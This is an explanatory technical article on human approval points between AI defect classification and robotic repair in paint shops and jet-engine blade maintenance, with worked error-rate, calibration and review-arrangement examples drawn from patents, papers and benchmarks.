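# Human approval between AI defect classification and robotic repair

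## How a defect label becomes a robot's movement

Automated inspection and repair uses sensors to find flaws in a part, software to assess them and robots to correct them. Manufacturers use it on painted car bodies, burrs on machined metal and aircraft surfaces that need preparation for a new coat. When people do this work by hand, an inspector examines the surface, decides what to do and passes the part to someone who repairs it. In an automated cell, software analyses the image and a robot makes the repair, and no person may be involved between the two steps. Human approval here means that a person agrees to the software's assessment, or to the repair it has planned, before the tool touches the part.

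An indication is a signal or image region that may be a defect and that nobody has judged yet. Defect classification is the AI system's output on whether an indication is a defect, what type it is and how severe it is. A false call is an error in which the system classifies sound material as defective. A missed defect is a real defect that the system classifies as sound or never flags. Disposition is the decision to accept, repair or reject the part. The toolpath is the planned route, force, speed and depth of the robot's tool, and actuation is the physical movement that follows.

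### A speck in the paint and a nick in a blade

How much a defect label matters depends on the part. In a car's clear coat, the transparent top layer of the paint, a speck of dirt raises a small bump called a nib. The usual repair is to sand the bump level and polish the spot until it matches the surrounding paint.

A nick in a compressor blade is one example. Compressor blades are small aerofoils, arranged in rows, that squeeze the air inside a jet engine. A US Army engine manual, *TM55-2840-251-23*, defines a nick as a sharp indentation, caused by an impact, where the blade has lost metal. Stress concentrates at the notch, so mechanics grind it out into a smooth, shallow scallop, a repair called blending.

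Both repairs remove material, but the consequences differ. Sanding a patch of sound clear coat wastes a few minutes and thins the coat slightly. Sanding too hard is worse. In *Paint Repair Process By Scenario*, a patent application by the abrasives maker 3M, Richardson, Hemes and colleagues (2022) warn that removing too much material can lead to a workpiece being scrapped. If the damage is less severe, the paint shop can respray the panel.

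Metal blended off a blade can't be replaced the way paint can be resprayed. *FAQ n.19053* (2014), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, tells maintenance firms to record the dimensions of the damage and of the metal removed or remaining, because those figures decide whether later damage at or near the same spot is allowable. Each blend therefore uses up part of an allowance. The FAA's *Developing Data for Major Repairs of Turbine Engine Parts* (2010) asks US repair developers to state any limit on how many times a repair may be repeated on one part. It lists compressor aerofoils among parts whose failure would not prevent a safe landing but may leave the aircraft or crew less able to cope with further trouble. AFGROW's handbook chapter *Blend-Out Repairs* says blending can shorten a structure's life if the tool accidentally gouges the material or the new shape concentrates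 stress. Leaning towards either kind of classification error is therefore unsafe, because a false call removes sound metal and a missed defect leaves the notch in service.

### From sensor to released part

The same nine steps describe both repairs, although real systems often merge some of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The part, under light or a scanner | Images, a height map or a point cloud (measured points in three dimensions) |
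| Detection | Sensor data | Indications and their coordinates |
| Classification | Each indication | Defect or not, type, size or severity |
| Disposition | The classification and the limits for that part | Accept, repair or reject |
| Choice of repair | Defect type and size, material | Process, tool and abrasive |
| Toolpath planning | The chosen process and the part's shape | Route, force, speed and depth |
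| Actuation | The toolpath | A changed surface |
| Re-inspection | The changed surface | A fresh measurement to compare with the target |
| Release | Measurements and repair record | A part that moves on, or one that stays back |

Deflectometry, a common sensing method for glossy paint, examines reflections in the surface instead of the surface itself. At BMW's Regensburg plant, large monitors throw black and white stripes onto the body, and cameras look for places where the reflected stripes bend (Graser, *Automated surface processing at BMW Group Plant Regensburg*). *Learning Framework for Robotic Paint Repair* (Hemes, Henderson and colleagues, 2024), a European patent also held by 3M, outlines the calculation. The camera takes four images of vertical stripes and four of horizontal ones, with the pattern shifted by a quarter of a cycle each time. Taking an arctangent across each set of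 four, then removing the jumps between cycles, gives a curvature map for that direction. The combined curvature at a pixel is √(H² + V²), where H and V are its values in the two maps, and a nib shows up as a patch of high values.

An inspection system can start assessing a defect before it has finished scanning the part. *Closed-loop sweep planning for robotic 3D laser inspection* (Cao, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an inspection cell only has to decide whether a part has a defect and whether that defect is small enough to pass. The system scans part of the surface, and a generative model produces several versions of the rest, each a competing hypothesis about the defect. A planner then picks the next laser sweep that would best distinguish the current conclusion from the alternatives, and scanning stops once confidence in the conclusion is high enough. This shortens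 inspection while keeping the probability of a wrong decision at a chosen level. Anyone reviewing the result would need to know which areas the laser measured and which the model filled in.

Blade damage classification has moved from manual inspection and ultrasound to neural networks. Wang et al. (2026), in *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, note that most of these detectors assume the images in use will look much like the training images.

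Moving from classification to disposition can be a matter of comparing a measurement with a limit, and the label determines which limit applies. In the Army manual, a dent is an impact mark that has displaced metal without removing it. For one type of first-stage blade, the depth limits on the leading and trailing edges are 0.055 inch (1.40 mm) for a dent and 0.050 inch (1.27 mm) for a nick. A short mark 0.052 inch deep is therefore within limits if the classifier labels it a dent, but not if it labels it a nick. Location also matters, because the same manual treats nicks as more critical towards the blade's root. Under a second Army manual, *TM 55-2840-241-23*, mechanics may blend edge damage on the outer two-thirds of a blade, removing as little material as possible, but must replace the whole compressor under certain conditions.

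A label can also switch the whole process from disassembly to repair. In the electronics cell described in *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026), a robot takes old control devices apart to recover components. If inspection finds a localised, repairable fault, such as a damaged capacitor, the cell can stop the disassembly and expose only that part for repair.

Once the disposition is "repair", software can plan the repair. The ARM Institute's *Automation of Manufacturing Defect Correction Using Robots* describes a deburring project in which the system scans the regions where it expects defects, picks out the defects beyond tolerance, generates the robot's path and moves the tool along it. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) has software that classifies areas of an aircraft surface and varies the abrasive and pressure to suit each area.

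Planning software can check its own plan too. In *MillBill* (2026), an AI model proposes machining operations, and a surrounding program builds the result, measures it against the target shape and looks for gouges. The program sends any defects it cannot correct back to the model, which may choose only from a fixed list of changes, such as a different tool or depth of cut. The loop ends after at most three builds. This kind of check catches a path that departs from the target shape, but it does not test whether the part needed cutting.

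### The direct link in the paint-repair patents

In the two 3M documents, few steps separate the defect label from the tool. In the version by Richardson and colleagues, a controller receives each defect's coordinates, type and approximate size, along with the material beneath it. It then selects a sanding, buffing or polishing process using rules that skilled operators have worked out from experience.

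The application's sample code branches on the defect type. For a nib, which is a bump, the program looks up the abrasive type, abrasive grade, dwell time, force profile, rotation speed and orbit in a nib table. A second lookup takes those settings and returns the polishing compound, time, force, speed and orbit. Craters, which are pits, have their own sanding table. Any other type goes to a case named "default", which also returns a full set of sanding and polishing settings. The code has no branch for leaving the paint alone or asking someone, so a defect that the classifier cannot name still gets sanded unless an earlier step has removed it from the list, which the application allows for.

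Richardson and colleagues themselves point out that a label giving a defect's type and severity grade is little help in predicting how an abrasive will perform on that defect. They would rather give the controller height maps or raw images.

Hemes and colleagues replace the table with a learned policy, a mapping from what the sensors observe to what the robot does. The claims of the American application, *Learning Framework for Robotic Paint Repair* (2021), reduce the link to five steps:

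1. Receive the coordinates and characteristics of each defect.
2. Send the coordinates to the robot controller, which brings the tool close to the defect.
3. Send the defect's characteristics and the state of the tool to a policy server.
4. Receive a repair action from the server.
5. Execute it.

The repair action can include the sander's speed, the pressure, the total time and the trajectory. The robot receives the trajectory as offsets from the centre of the defect, so it must locate that centre accurately. The first inspection often happens well upstream, and the position error can be "on the order of inches" by the time the body reaches the repair station. The robot therefore takes new close-range images before it starts.

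The policy improves by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gets a numerical reward, in this case for the quality of the repair. The defect starts in a state called Initial and can pass through Sanded and Polished to Completed. The policy can choose to sand, polish, tend the abrasive disc, or declare the job complete. Declaring it complete from the Initial state means "do not repair", and is intended for defects that are beyond repair or that a repair would make worse. This improves on the default branch because the system can decline a repair. But it also puts the choice of whether to repair inside the learned policy, so there is no separate decision for a person to review. After each pass, the sensors examine the surface and the robot may repeat the step. A final inspection provides data for further learning. The robot does not wait for a person's approval at any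 step.

Patents describe inventors' designs, which may differ from what any factory uses. They are useful here because they describe each transfer of data in detail.

### Who decides, and when

Working systems give the person one of three roles. In the first, the person makes the decisions and the robot only carries them out. *Teleoperated In-Situ Repair of an Aeroengine* describes such a system, which Alatorre, Nasser and colleagues built with Rolls-Royce to repair nicked compressor blades. A thin robot enters the engine through an inspection port and measures the damage with a stereo camera. A remote operator marks the bounds of the defect on the resulting point cloud and sets the shape and size of the blend. Internet delay made joystick control impractical, since feedback arrived almost a second after an action in one test, so the operator sends a complete path and the robot grinds it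 in thin passes. The operator can pause the work to measure again and correct the path, then approves the finished blend before the robot withdraws.

In a trial on eleven deliberately damaged blades, the robot made thirty passes of at most 0.032 mm each, to limit the damage any one pass could do. The median error between the intended and the measured shape was 0.064 mm, close to the 0.05 mm accuracy quoted for the scanner that measured it. This error measures how accurately the robot cut the shape it was given, but the operator had to judge whether that shape was right.

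Other systems divide the work similarly. In *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy* (2024), the operator sets the bounds and parameters for sanding, then adjusts the robot as it works or has it sand an area again. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), the operator periodically checks a height map of the part and decides whether to continue, reposition it or stop.

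In the second arrangement, the system proposes a repair and a person approves it. The robot in *Using Augmented Reality to Assess and Modify Mobile Manipulator Surface Repair Plans* (2023) searches for corrosion and plans a coating repair for each patch it finds. A person wearing a headset sees the detected area overlaid on the real surface and taps "Repair", "Modify" or "Reject". This menu is an approval point, a step where the robot may not continue until a person agrees. Quality assurance uses a related but stricter term, "hold point", for a stage that work may not pass without a named party's consent.

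These two arrangements can overlap. With the spraying software of PickNik Robotics (2026), the operator picks the region on a live camera image, then reviews the path the software generates before starting the robot.

In the third arrangement, the system acts and a person inspects afterwards. At Regensburg, the software classifies deviations in the paint, and four robots sand and polish them on up to 1,000 vehicles a day. Employees then finish the edges and other places the robots cannot treat, and carry out the final inspection. A laser projector uses the recorded data to mark the relevant areas for them, so it does not mark specks that the cameras missed. Graser writes that no bump can escape detection, but gives no rate of missed defects or false calls. An inspector at this stage can still keep a bad body from leaving the plant, but cannot restore clear coat that the robots sanded off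 because of a false call. Such a loss is tolerable on a car door but would be much harder to defend on a blade.

### The right repair and the safe movement

Approving a repair is separate from robot safety, though the two are easy to confuse because both can stop the machine. Robot safety concerns whether anyone is within reach of the arm and whether it will halt if someone steps in. In the system of Hemes and colleagues, the robot's own controller handles this, generally together with dedicated safety controllers that monitor the cell. The policy server, a different computer working on different data, chooses the repair.

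A robotic cell can pass every safety check and still grind a blade that has no defect. A correct repair can also be unsafe if it begins while a technician's hand is on the part. In the blade robot of Alatorre and colleagues, load sensors on the tendons detect collisions and broken cables, and the robot retreats to a safe position if the network fails. These features protect the engine and the robot from a faulty movement, but they would work just as well if the operator had marked the wrong blade. Different rules govern whether a movement is safe and whether a repair is correct, and different people are often responsible for each. Having an emergency stop within reach therefore does not mean the operator has approved the repair.

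## What goes wrong when the classification drives the tool directly

When a robot acts on a classification without waiting for a person to approve it, a classification error can cause the robot to cut into sound material, leave a flaw in place, make the wrong repair, or make the right repair in the wrong place.

### Repairs to sound material

After a false call, the robot works on material that needs no repair, thinning good clear coat or using up part of a blade's repair allowance. Re-inspection is unlikely to reveal the mistake because it only compares the finished surface with the planned shape.

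False calls can outnumber real defects even when the classifier is accurate, because most material is sound. Suppose a system inspects 10,000 regions, of which 1% are defective, and it finds 95% of the defects and correctly passes 98% of the sound regions. It would flag 95 defective regions and 198 sound ones.

| | Robot repairs | Robot leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective regions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
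| Sound regions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All regions | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The robot makes 293 repairs, and 198 of them, about 68%, are on sound material. In general, let p be the share of regions that are defective, s the share of defects the system finds and c the share of sound regions it passes. The share of unneeded repairs is then:

(1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + ps]

Finding every defect would barely help, since 66% of repairs would still be unneeded. The defect rate matters far more. Unneeded repairs would make up only 16% of the total if 10% of regions were defective, but 95% if 0.1% were. At the original defect rate of 1%, the system would have to pass about 99.9% of sound regions to bring unneeded repairs down to 10% of the total.

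Showing that a system performs that well requires many sound samples. Deng (2026) calculates how many in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*. Suppose a manufacturer sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among n sound samples. The true false-call rate can exceed a target α only if all n samples came from the lower-scoring part of the sound material, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, so a target of 1% needs at least 299 sound samples, and 150 samples cannot support a target below 1.98%. By the same formula, the one-in-ten goal above would need about 2,800. The guarantee also assumes that the samples are independent and that conditions stay the same afterwards.

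### Defects that stay in the part

When the system misses a defect, the part moves to the next step unrepaired. If that step is coating, the robot covers the defect and makes it harder to find.

Published scores may not show how often this happens. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A robot needs a threshold to decide what to repair, and AUROC doesn't measure how many defects the system catches at a given threshold. Deng tested three detectors on production images, setting each threshold to keep false alarms below 10%. One detector had an AUROC of 0.974 across all the defect types in its image set, but at its threshold it caught an average of only 70.7% of the small point defects and flagged 6.8% of the sound images. The share it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which sound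 images Deng used to set it up, although the AUROC hardly changed. If these average rates held in the 10,000-region example, the robot would miss 29 of the 100 defects and make about 673 repairs on sound material.

Sometimes the defect isn't visible in the image. In *How to Build an Autonomous Defect Detector with Physical AI* (2026), a tutorial from the computer-vision company Roboflow, a small robot arm removes scratched or drilled wooden blocks from a desk. Bright overhead light turned the tops of the blocks pure white in the camera image and hid the scratches until the builder changed the exposure settings. A person reviewing the same image would not have found the scratches either.

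To measure this effect, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting set-ups for *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*. On average, their detection models could reliably pick out a defect in only about 75% of the images of defective objects.

### Wrong names and unfamiliar flaws

Telling a good part from a bad one is easier than naming what is wrong with it. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find seven types of defect on semiconductor wafers. The test images had lighting, textures and defect sizes that the training images lacked. The winning entry scored 0.992 out of 1 on a combined measure of flagging images with defects and passing images without them. It scored 0.746 for naming the defect,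 measured by macro-F1, which balances false calls against misses and gives rare types the same weight as common ones. The runner-up had a perfect score on the first measure but only 0.665 on the second.

The winning team had to add a step that used each defect's outline to correct confusion between chips and stains. That confusion matters for a repair robot because a stain may only need cleaning, while a chip is missing material. Severity grading went better. In a separate track with four grades, from acceptable to grossly defective, the best entry scored 0.907 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger errors lower the score more.

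A typical classifier also mislabels new kinds of flaw, because it divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it learned in training. If those classes are nibs, craters and scratches, it has to label a blister as one of the three, and the robot then follows the recipe for that class. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, warn that a model trained on few samples may give an unfamiliar defect a known label with high confidence. Factories normally have few samples to train on. Failures are rare by design, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment*, so a model can do well on common cases while ignoring the outliers that matter most for safety.

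Anomaly detection avoids part of this problem. An anomaly detector learns only what sound parts look like and flags anything that differs, so it can catch a flaw nobody has seen before. It usually can't name the flaw, though, so it can't choose a repair. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues combine anomaly detection with classification to inspect the printing on Philips electric shavers. In their design, an anomaly detector flags suspect units, a classifier names the defect, and uncertain cases go to a person. They have tested the classifier but not yet the whole pipeline on a running line.

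### The right repair in the wrong place

Even when the label is correct, the tool does harm if it goes to the wrong spot. Software converts the defect's position from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. If the angle used in the conversion is wrong by θ, a point at distance L shifts by L × tan θ. At 1 metre, an error of 0.5° shifts the point by about 8.7 mm.

On a compressor blade, a shift of 8.7 mm would put the grinder on sound metal and leave the nick untouched. A correct label would then have the same effect as a false call and a missed defect combined. To keep the shift below 0.5 mm at 1 metre, the angle would have to be accurate to about 0.03°. Moving the camera closer also helps, since the same 0.5° error at 100 mm shifts the tool by only 0.9 mm. This is one benefit of the close-range images that the paint robot of Hemes and colleagues takes before it starts.

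The arm in the Roboflow tutorial had a mean position error of 1.8 mm, which is good enough to lift a wooden block with a suction cup. The software stops a move if the arm's reported position is more than 10 mm from the commanded one. This check catches an arm that fails to follow its command, but not a command that was wrong. After each pick, the software uses the camera to check that the block is gone, but not whether it was defective.

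The detector can also give the wrong location. In one of Deng's tests, a detector raised an alarm in 43 of 123 trials on defective images, but its highest-scoring spot touched the defect in only three of those 43, so a tool sent there would have missed the defect in the other 40. Another detector raised an alarm that overlapped the defect in 68.7% of trials, but the figure was still 68.0% when Deng compared its output with defect outlines from other images. The defects tended to appear in similar positions, so the overlap was almost no better than chance. Results on a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, were clearly better than chance, with 20 to 23 more overlaps per 100 defective images. A manufacturer would therefore need to test location separately before using it to guide a tool.

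### Why a confidence score is not enough

One safeguard is to let the robot act only when the classifier's confidence is high. This works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers. The older ones were overconfident, and became more so as the images grew less like the training data. The newer ones tended to be underconfident on images similar to their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that rescales the network's raw outputs, cut that gap to 0.016. But when the researchers heavily distorted the images, every correction they tried left another new model, EVA,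 worse calibrated than with no correction. Their findings on everyday photographs also did not carry over well to medical images, so a factory would have to check calibration on its own parts.

Industrial results are mixed as well. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) covers several inspection tasks, including 3D printing and metal pans, and reports that a standard correction improved the probability estimates in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. On the metal pans, however, one model's accuracy fell from 0.910 to 0.641 after the correction, even though it ranked defective images above sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. That task had no independent set of images for calibration. A robot using the corrected scores would have made the wrong choice on more than a third of the pans.

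More training data doesn't necessarily fix calibration. When Sapoutzoglou and colleagues increased their training set from 50 to 500 images per class, mostly synthetic, one classifier's accuracy rose from 0.667 to 0.833. Its calibration error fell from 0.237 to 0.092 at 100 images per class, then rose to 0.245 at 500. These figures are rough because the test set had only 24 images. On an easier task, the same type of model had an estimated epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to limited knowledge) of zero, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a person would have sent none. The researchers attribute the zero to the estimation method and the small test set.

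### When the factory stops looking like the training data

Distribution shift makes all of these errors more likely. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes how a product's appearance changes with lighting, humidity, tool wear and new batches of material, even when the product itself stays the same. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points when researchers replaced only the backgrounds in a well-known set of inspection images. Anyone able to tamper with the camera images could also cause such errors on purpose.

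That well-known set, MVTec AD, is now too easy to separate good detectors from poor ones. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, has eight kinds of object, harder defects and real changes in lighting. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on it. Entrants trained their systems only on defect-free parts. The organisers then tested the systems on images with private correct answers, first under the training lighting and then under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. The score is a pixel-level F1, which balances missed defect pixels against falsely marked ones. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) improved on the 2025 winner.

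| System | F1, training lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD, an earlier detector | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The F1 score falls when the system finds a defect but draws its outline badly, as well as when it misses one, so an F1 of 57% doesn't mean that it misses 43% of defects. Bad outlines are still a problem for a robot that plans its toolpath from them. The newer systems lose only a few points when the lighting changes, so most of the remaining difficulty lies in the defects themselves. Results also vary widely between materials. Under the training lighting, SuperADD scored 88.5% on fabric, 55.7% on sheet metal and 11.6% on metal cans. Its score on cans fell to 0.4% when the lighting varied. Roming and colleagues note that SuperADD often misses very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, so it may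 also miss fine damage on a shiny blade.

A system can also keep recognising defective images while getting worse at locating the defect. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests two versions of a detector that four of the five leading 2025 entries used. Under one changed lighting condition, the first version lost 5.1 points at separating defective images from sound ones and 4.3 points at locating defects. The second lost only 1.7 points on separation but 9.3 on location. The comparison uses one training run and few sound images per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The second version could still be the worse choice for a repair robot, despite its better separation score.

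The closest benchmark to the blade case is AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blade images in which the background, lighting and viewpoint change between training and testing. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUROC of 71.0% on AeBAD-S for PatchCore, a widely used detector that reaches 99.1% on the original MVTec AD. The two sets also differ in their objects and defects, so these changes don't explain the whole gap, but comparisons within AeBAD-S confirm that a new viewpoint alone substantially reduces detection performance.

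Defects are also far more common in benchmarks than on a production line. According to *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), 1,149 of the 1,639 test images in AeBAD-S show damage. On that set, a system that found 95% of defects and passed 98% of sound images would make fewer than 1% of its repairs on sound blades. In the earlier example, where defects were rare, 68% of repairs were unneeded at the same rates.

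Shift tends to increase false calls in particular. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that changes in lighting can make a system reject good parts, and Sun and colleagues say that controlling false alarms under changed conditions was the main bottleneck in their competition. In the 10,000-region example, if the system passed 95% of sound regions instead of 98%, repairs on sound material would rise from 198 to 495. Real factories may be harder still, since public datasets only partly reflect the variation on a production line, according to *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark in which products and imaging conditions change over time.

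### A soldering robot on a working production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a factory robot that acted on its own classifications. The robot assembles parts rather than repairing them, but the link from classification to action is similar. At the Pohang factory of the robot maker Neuromeka, a two-armed robot picked up electric motors, inserted three cables into each one and soldered them. Engineers programmed the predictable movements conventionally. Neural networks handled the parts of the job that varied, such as guiding a flexible cable into a hole with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and each learned task needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data. For insertion, the network also estimated the probability that the cable was in place, and the program moved on once this passed 0.95.

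The robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages, and produced 108 motors. Of its 324 cable insertions and solderings, 322 succeeded (99.4%), so at most two motors needed rework. A run this short can't rule out a true failure rate of around 2% per cable.

In both failures, the cable tip caught the edge of the hole and bent as the robot pushed, then snapped in and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, so the network registered success and the program ended the insertion. The cable then settled only partly in the hole. The classification was correct when the network made it, so a higher confidence threshold might not have helped. An operator found both faults during routine quality checks and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

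After the factory run, the team added a system to detect eight kinds of anomaly. They tested it by causing each fault deliberately.

| Anomaly | How the system detects it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Motor of the wrong size | Size of the motor's outline in the image | 100% |
| Foreign object or misplaced motor | A vision-language model compares the scene with a normal one | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Comparison with images of correctly loaded cables | 96.7% |
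| Faulty lighting or blocked camera | Image brightness | 100% |
| Insertion ended too early | Success signal must last for 0.5 seconds | 100% |
| Insertion failed | Time limit | 100% |
| Soldering failed | Cable position after the clamp opens | 78% |
| Solder feeder fault | Signal from the feeder | 100% |

Each rate comes from 60 trials that mixed normal and faulty conditions, and the published figures don't separate missed faults from false alarms. Soldering has the lowest rate and is checked indirectly. The robot opens the clamp and uses the insertion network to see whether the cable has dropped back into the hole, which would mean the solder had not held it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on solder joints could do better.

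Operators still inspect the finished motors when they unload them, every 12 to 15 minutes, because of the 78% rate and the possibility of unanticipated faults. At 159 seconds per motor, the robot finishes about five between visits, so an undetected fault in the soldering iron could affect several motors before anyone looks. That risk is acceptable for a joint that takes under a minute to correct, but not for a blade that the robot has already ground.

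### The case for letting the robot act

The same factory run also gives manufacturers good reasons to let robots act without approval. The robot was slower than experienced workers, at 159 seconds per motor against 141, but its times varied less, and workers occasionally needed more than three minutes to correct a mistake. Allowing for workers' breaks, Kim and colleagues projected that the robot would overtake a person after about an hour. The robot also freed the operator to run another machine and test finished motors, which they estimate would cut that stage of production from 319 seconds per motor to between 160 and 176. When fifty people judged six solder joints by appearance, the two made by the robot received 78 of 100 votes, compared with about 33 expected by chance.

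Waiting for a person would reduce these gains. Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) report in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* that on some lines, a circuit-board component passes the camera and goes into place in under ten seconds. The shaver inspection system needs about a second per image. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 293 proposed repairs in the earlier example would take a person more than an hour and a half. Human inspectors also tire, disagree with one another and miss defects, so adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision.

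These arguments are strongest where a mistake is easy to reverse. If the desktop arm throws out a good wooden block, someone can take it back out of the chute.

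## Where along the pipeline a person can approve

A manufacturer can ask for a person's approval at six points: after the classification, after the disposition, after software has planned the repair, just before the tool touches the part, between passes of the tool, and before the repaired part moves on. The choice determines what evidence the person sees. For example, a person who approves the classification does so before seeing the toolpath, and after the repair the original defect is no longer visible.

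### What each approval can catch

To approve a classification, a person looks at the sensor data and agrees or disagrees with the label. This can catch a false call or a misnamed defect, such as a chip labelled as a stain, but not errors that arise later, such as a misplaced tool. The review need not delay the robot, since the person can work through a batch of images away from the cell while the robot is busy with other parts. If each of the 1,000 car bodies that BMW's Regensburg plant can process in a day had three proposed repairs, reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about two people's shifts.

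To approve the disposition, a person also needs to know the flaw's size and location, the limits for that location and the part's repair history. They can then refuse a repair even if the label is right, for example because earlier blends have used up a blade's allowance. Much of the extra time is spent finding records, so the approval is faster if the software shows them on the same screen. The toolpath does not exist yet, so this approval cannot catch errors in it.

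Approving the repair plan lets the person see where the tool will go. *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (Willibald, Martensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the German Aerospace Center in which the user marks an area to sand, excludes any part the robot should leave alone, and watches a virtual robot run the path before the real one moves. The researchers compared several interfaces in two studies of 20 people each. In one task, the robot had to sand the top of a box without touching the protectors on its corners. One interface neither showed what the robot had learned nor let users edit it, and participants rated their understanding significantly lower with it than with any other. Most of the headset interfaces improved understanding but took more mental effort. A tablet with a projector that drew the area onto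 the workpiece improved understanding without the extra effort.

These are the participants' own ratings, and the studies did not measure how many bad plans people caught. Participants could program a task in a few minutes. If checking each finished plan took two minutes, a person would need nearly ten hours to check the 293 proposed repairs in the earlier 10,000-region example.

A plan can also look right on screen but be wrong on the part if the part has shifted since the scan, because the image and the path drawn over it both show the old position. A headset that draws the plan on the real surface, like the one in *Using Augmented Reality to Assess and Modify Mobile Manipulator Surface Repair Plans*, lets the person see whether the outline covers the damage and exclude parts of the corroded area from the repair.

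A person can next approve the repair when the tool is in position but not yet touching the part. At General Motors' plant in Spring Hill, Tennessee, paint-repair robots first bring the tool to 100 mm above the car's surface and within 5 mm of the defect, according to FANUC America's *First-Ever Robotic Paint Repair Solution on a Moving Automotive Line*, a case study by the robots' supplier. A stop at that height would let a person notice that the tool was over the wrong spot or that the wrong car was in the station. The person could tell little about whether the label was right unless a screen also showed the original images. Waiting here is expensive because the robot, the station and the part all stand idle until someone answers.

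Pausing for approval between passes limits how much damage a wrong repair can do. A blend might need thirty passes of 0.032 mm each, the maximum depth per pass in the blade trial by Alatorre and colleagues. If the blend were a mistake, finishing it would remove 0.96 mm of metal, but a person who stopped it after the first pass would limit the loss to 0.032 mm. During a pause, the person can also find damage that runs deeper than the scan indicated. However, thirty checks of 30 seconds each would add 15 minutes to the job.

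Remote operators especially need these pauses, because their commands arrive late. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality*, a robot holds a 3D-printed metal part in a bowl of abrasive material. A command and its response took 563 milliseconds on average, mainly because the robot's controller checked for new commands only at intervals. A tool moving at 50 mm per second would travel 28 mm in that time. The operator cannot tell when to stop from the robot's position alone, so the researchers periodically measure the surface outside the finishing process.

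The last approval comes after the repair, before the part moves on. The inspector can catch a poor repair, and can also catch a defect the AI missed if they examine the whole part. The robot doesn't have to wait, because it can start on the next part. But any sound material it removed is already gone, and a coating may hide the surface underneath.

### Why approving proposed repairs never catches missed defects

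Before release, a reviewer usually sees only what the AI has flagged. If the AI misses a defect, no repair is proposed, and the reviewer has nothing to approve or refuse.

Suppose the AI misses 5% of defects, a person inspecting alone misses 20%, and their errors are independent. If the person examines everything and the robot repairs whatever either of them finds, the share that both miss is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If the person sees only the items the AI flags, the miss rate is at least 5%, however skilled the person is, and higher if the person rejects some real defects as false calls.

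| Arrangement | Defects missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 |
| Person alone | 20 |
| Person sees everything, and a find by either counts | 1 |
| Person sees only flagged items and never rejects a real defect | 5 |
| Person sees only flagged items and rejects 20% of the real defects among them | 24 |

The 24 defects in the last row are the 5 that the AI missed plus 19 of the 95 it found. Reviewing only flagged items can therefore be worse than having a person inspect without AI. With these figures, it is better only if the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer than about 16% of the real defects the AI flagged.

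Reviewing flagged items reduces needless repairs. In the 10,000-region example, the AI flagged 95 defects and 198 sound regions. If the reviewer rejected the flags on 20% of those defects and 90% of those sound regions, the robot would make 96 repairs instead of 293. The share of repairs made on sound material would fall from 68% to about 21%, but the number of defects left in place would rise from 5 to 24. That might be a good trade for specks in paint, but it would be a bad one for nicks in compressor blades.

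The 1% figure also depends on the person and the AI missing different defects. If both struggle with faint scratches, and the person misses half of the defects that the AI missed, the joint miss rate is 2.5%. If both work from the same overexposed image, the joint miss rate could be the full 5%.

Examining all 10,000 regions would take more than five and a half hours, even at 2 seconds each. Checking a random sample is quicker but catches few missed defects. The 9,707 regions that the AI did not flag contain only 5, so a sample of 500 would include at least one about 23% of the time. Sampling is more useful for estimating the AI's miss rate over many parts.

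A manufacturer could instead lower the AI's threshold so that it flags more regions, and rely on the reviewer to remove the extra false calls. Suppose the AI then found 99% of defects but passed only 90% of sound regions. It would flag 1,089 regions, and reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take about six hours. The AI would miss fewer defects, but the reviewer still wouldn't catch any that it missed.

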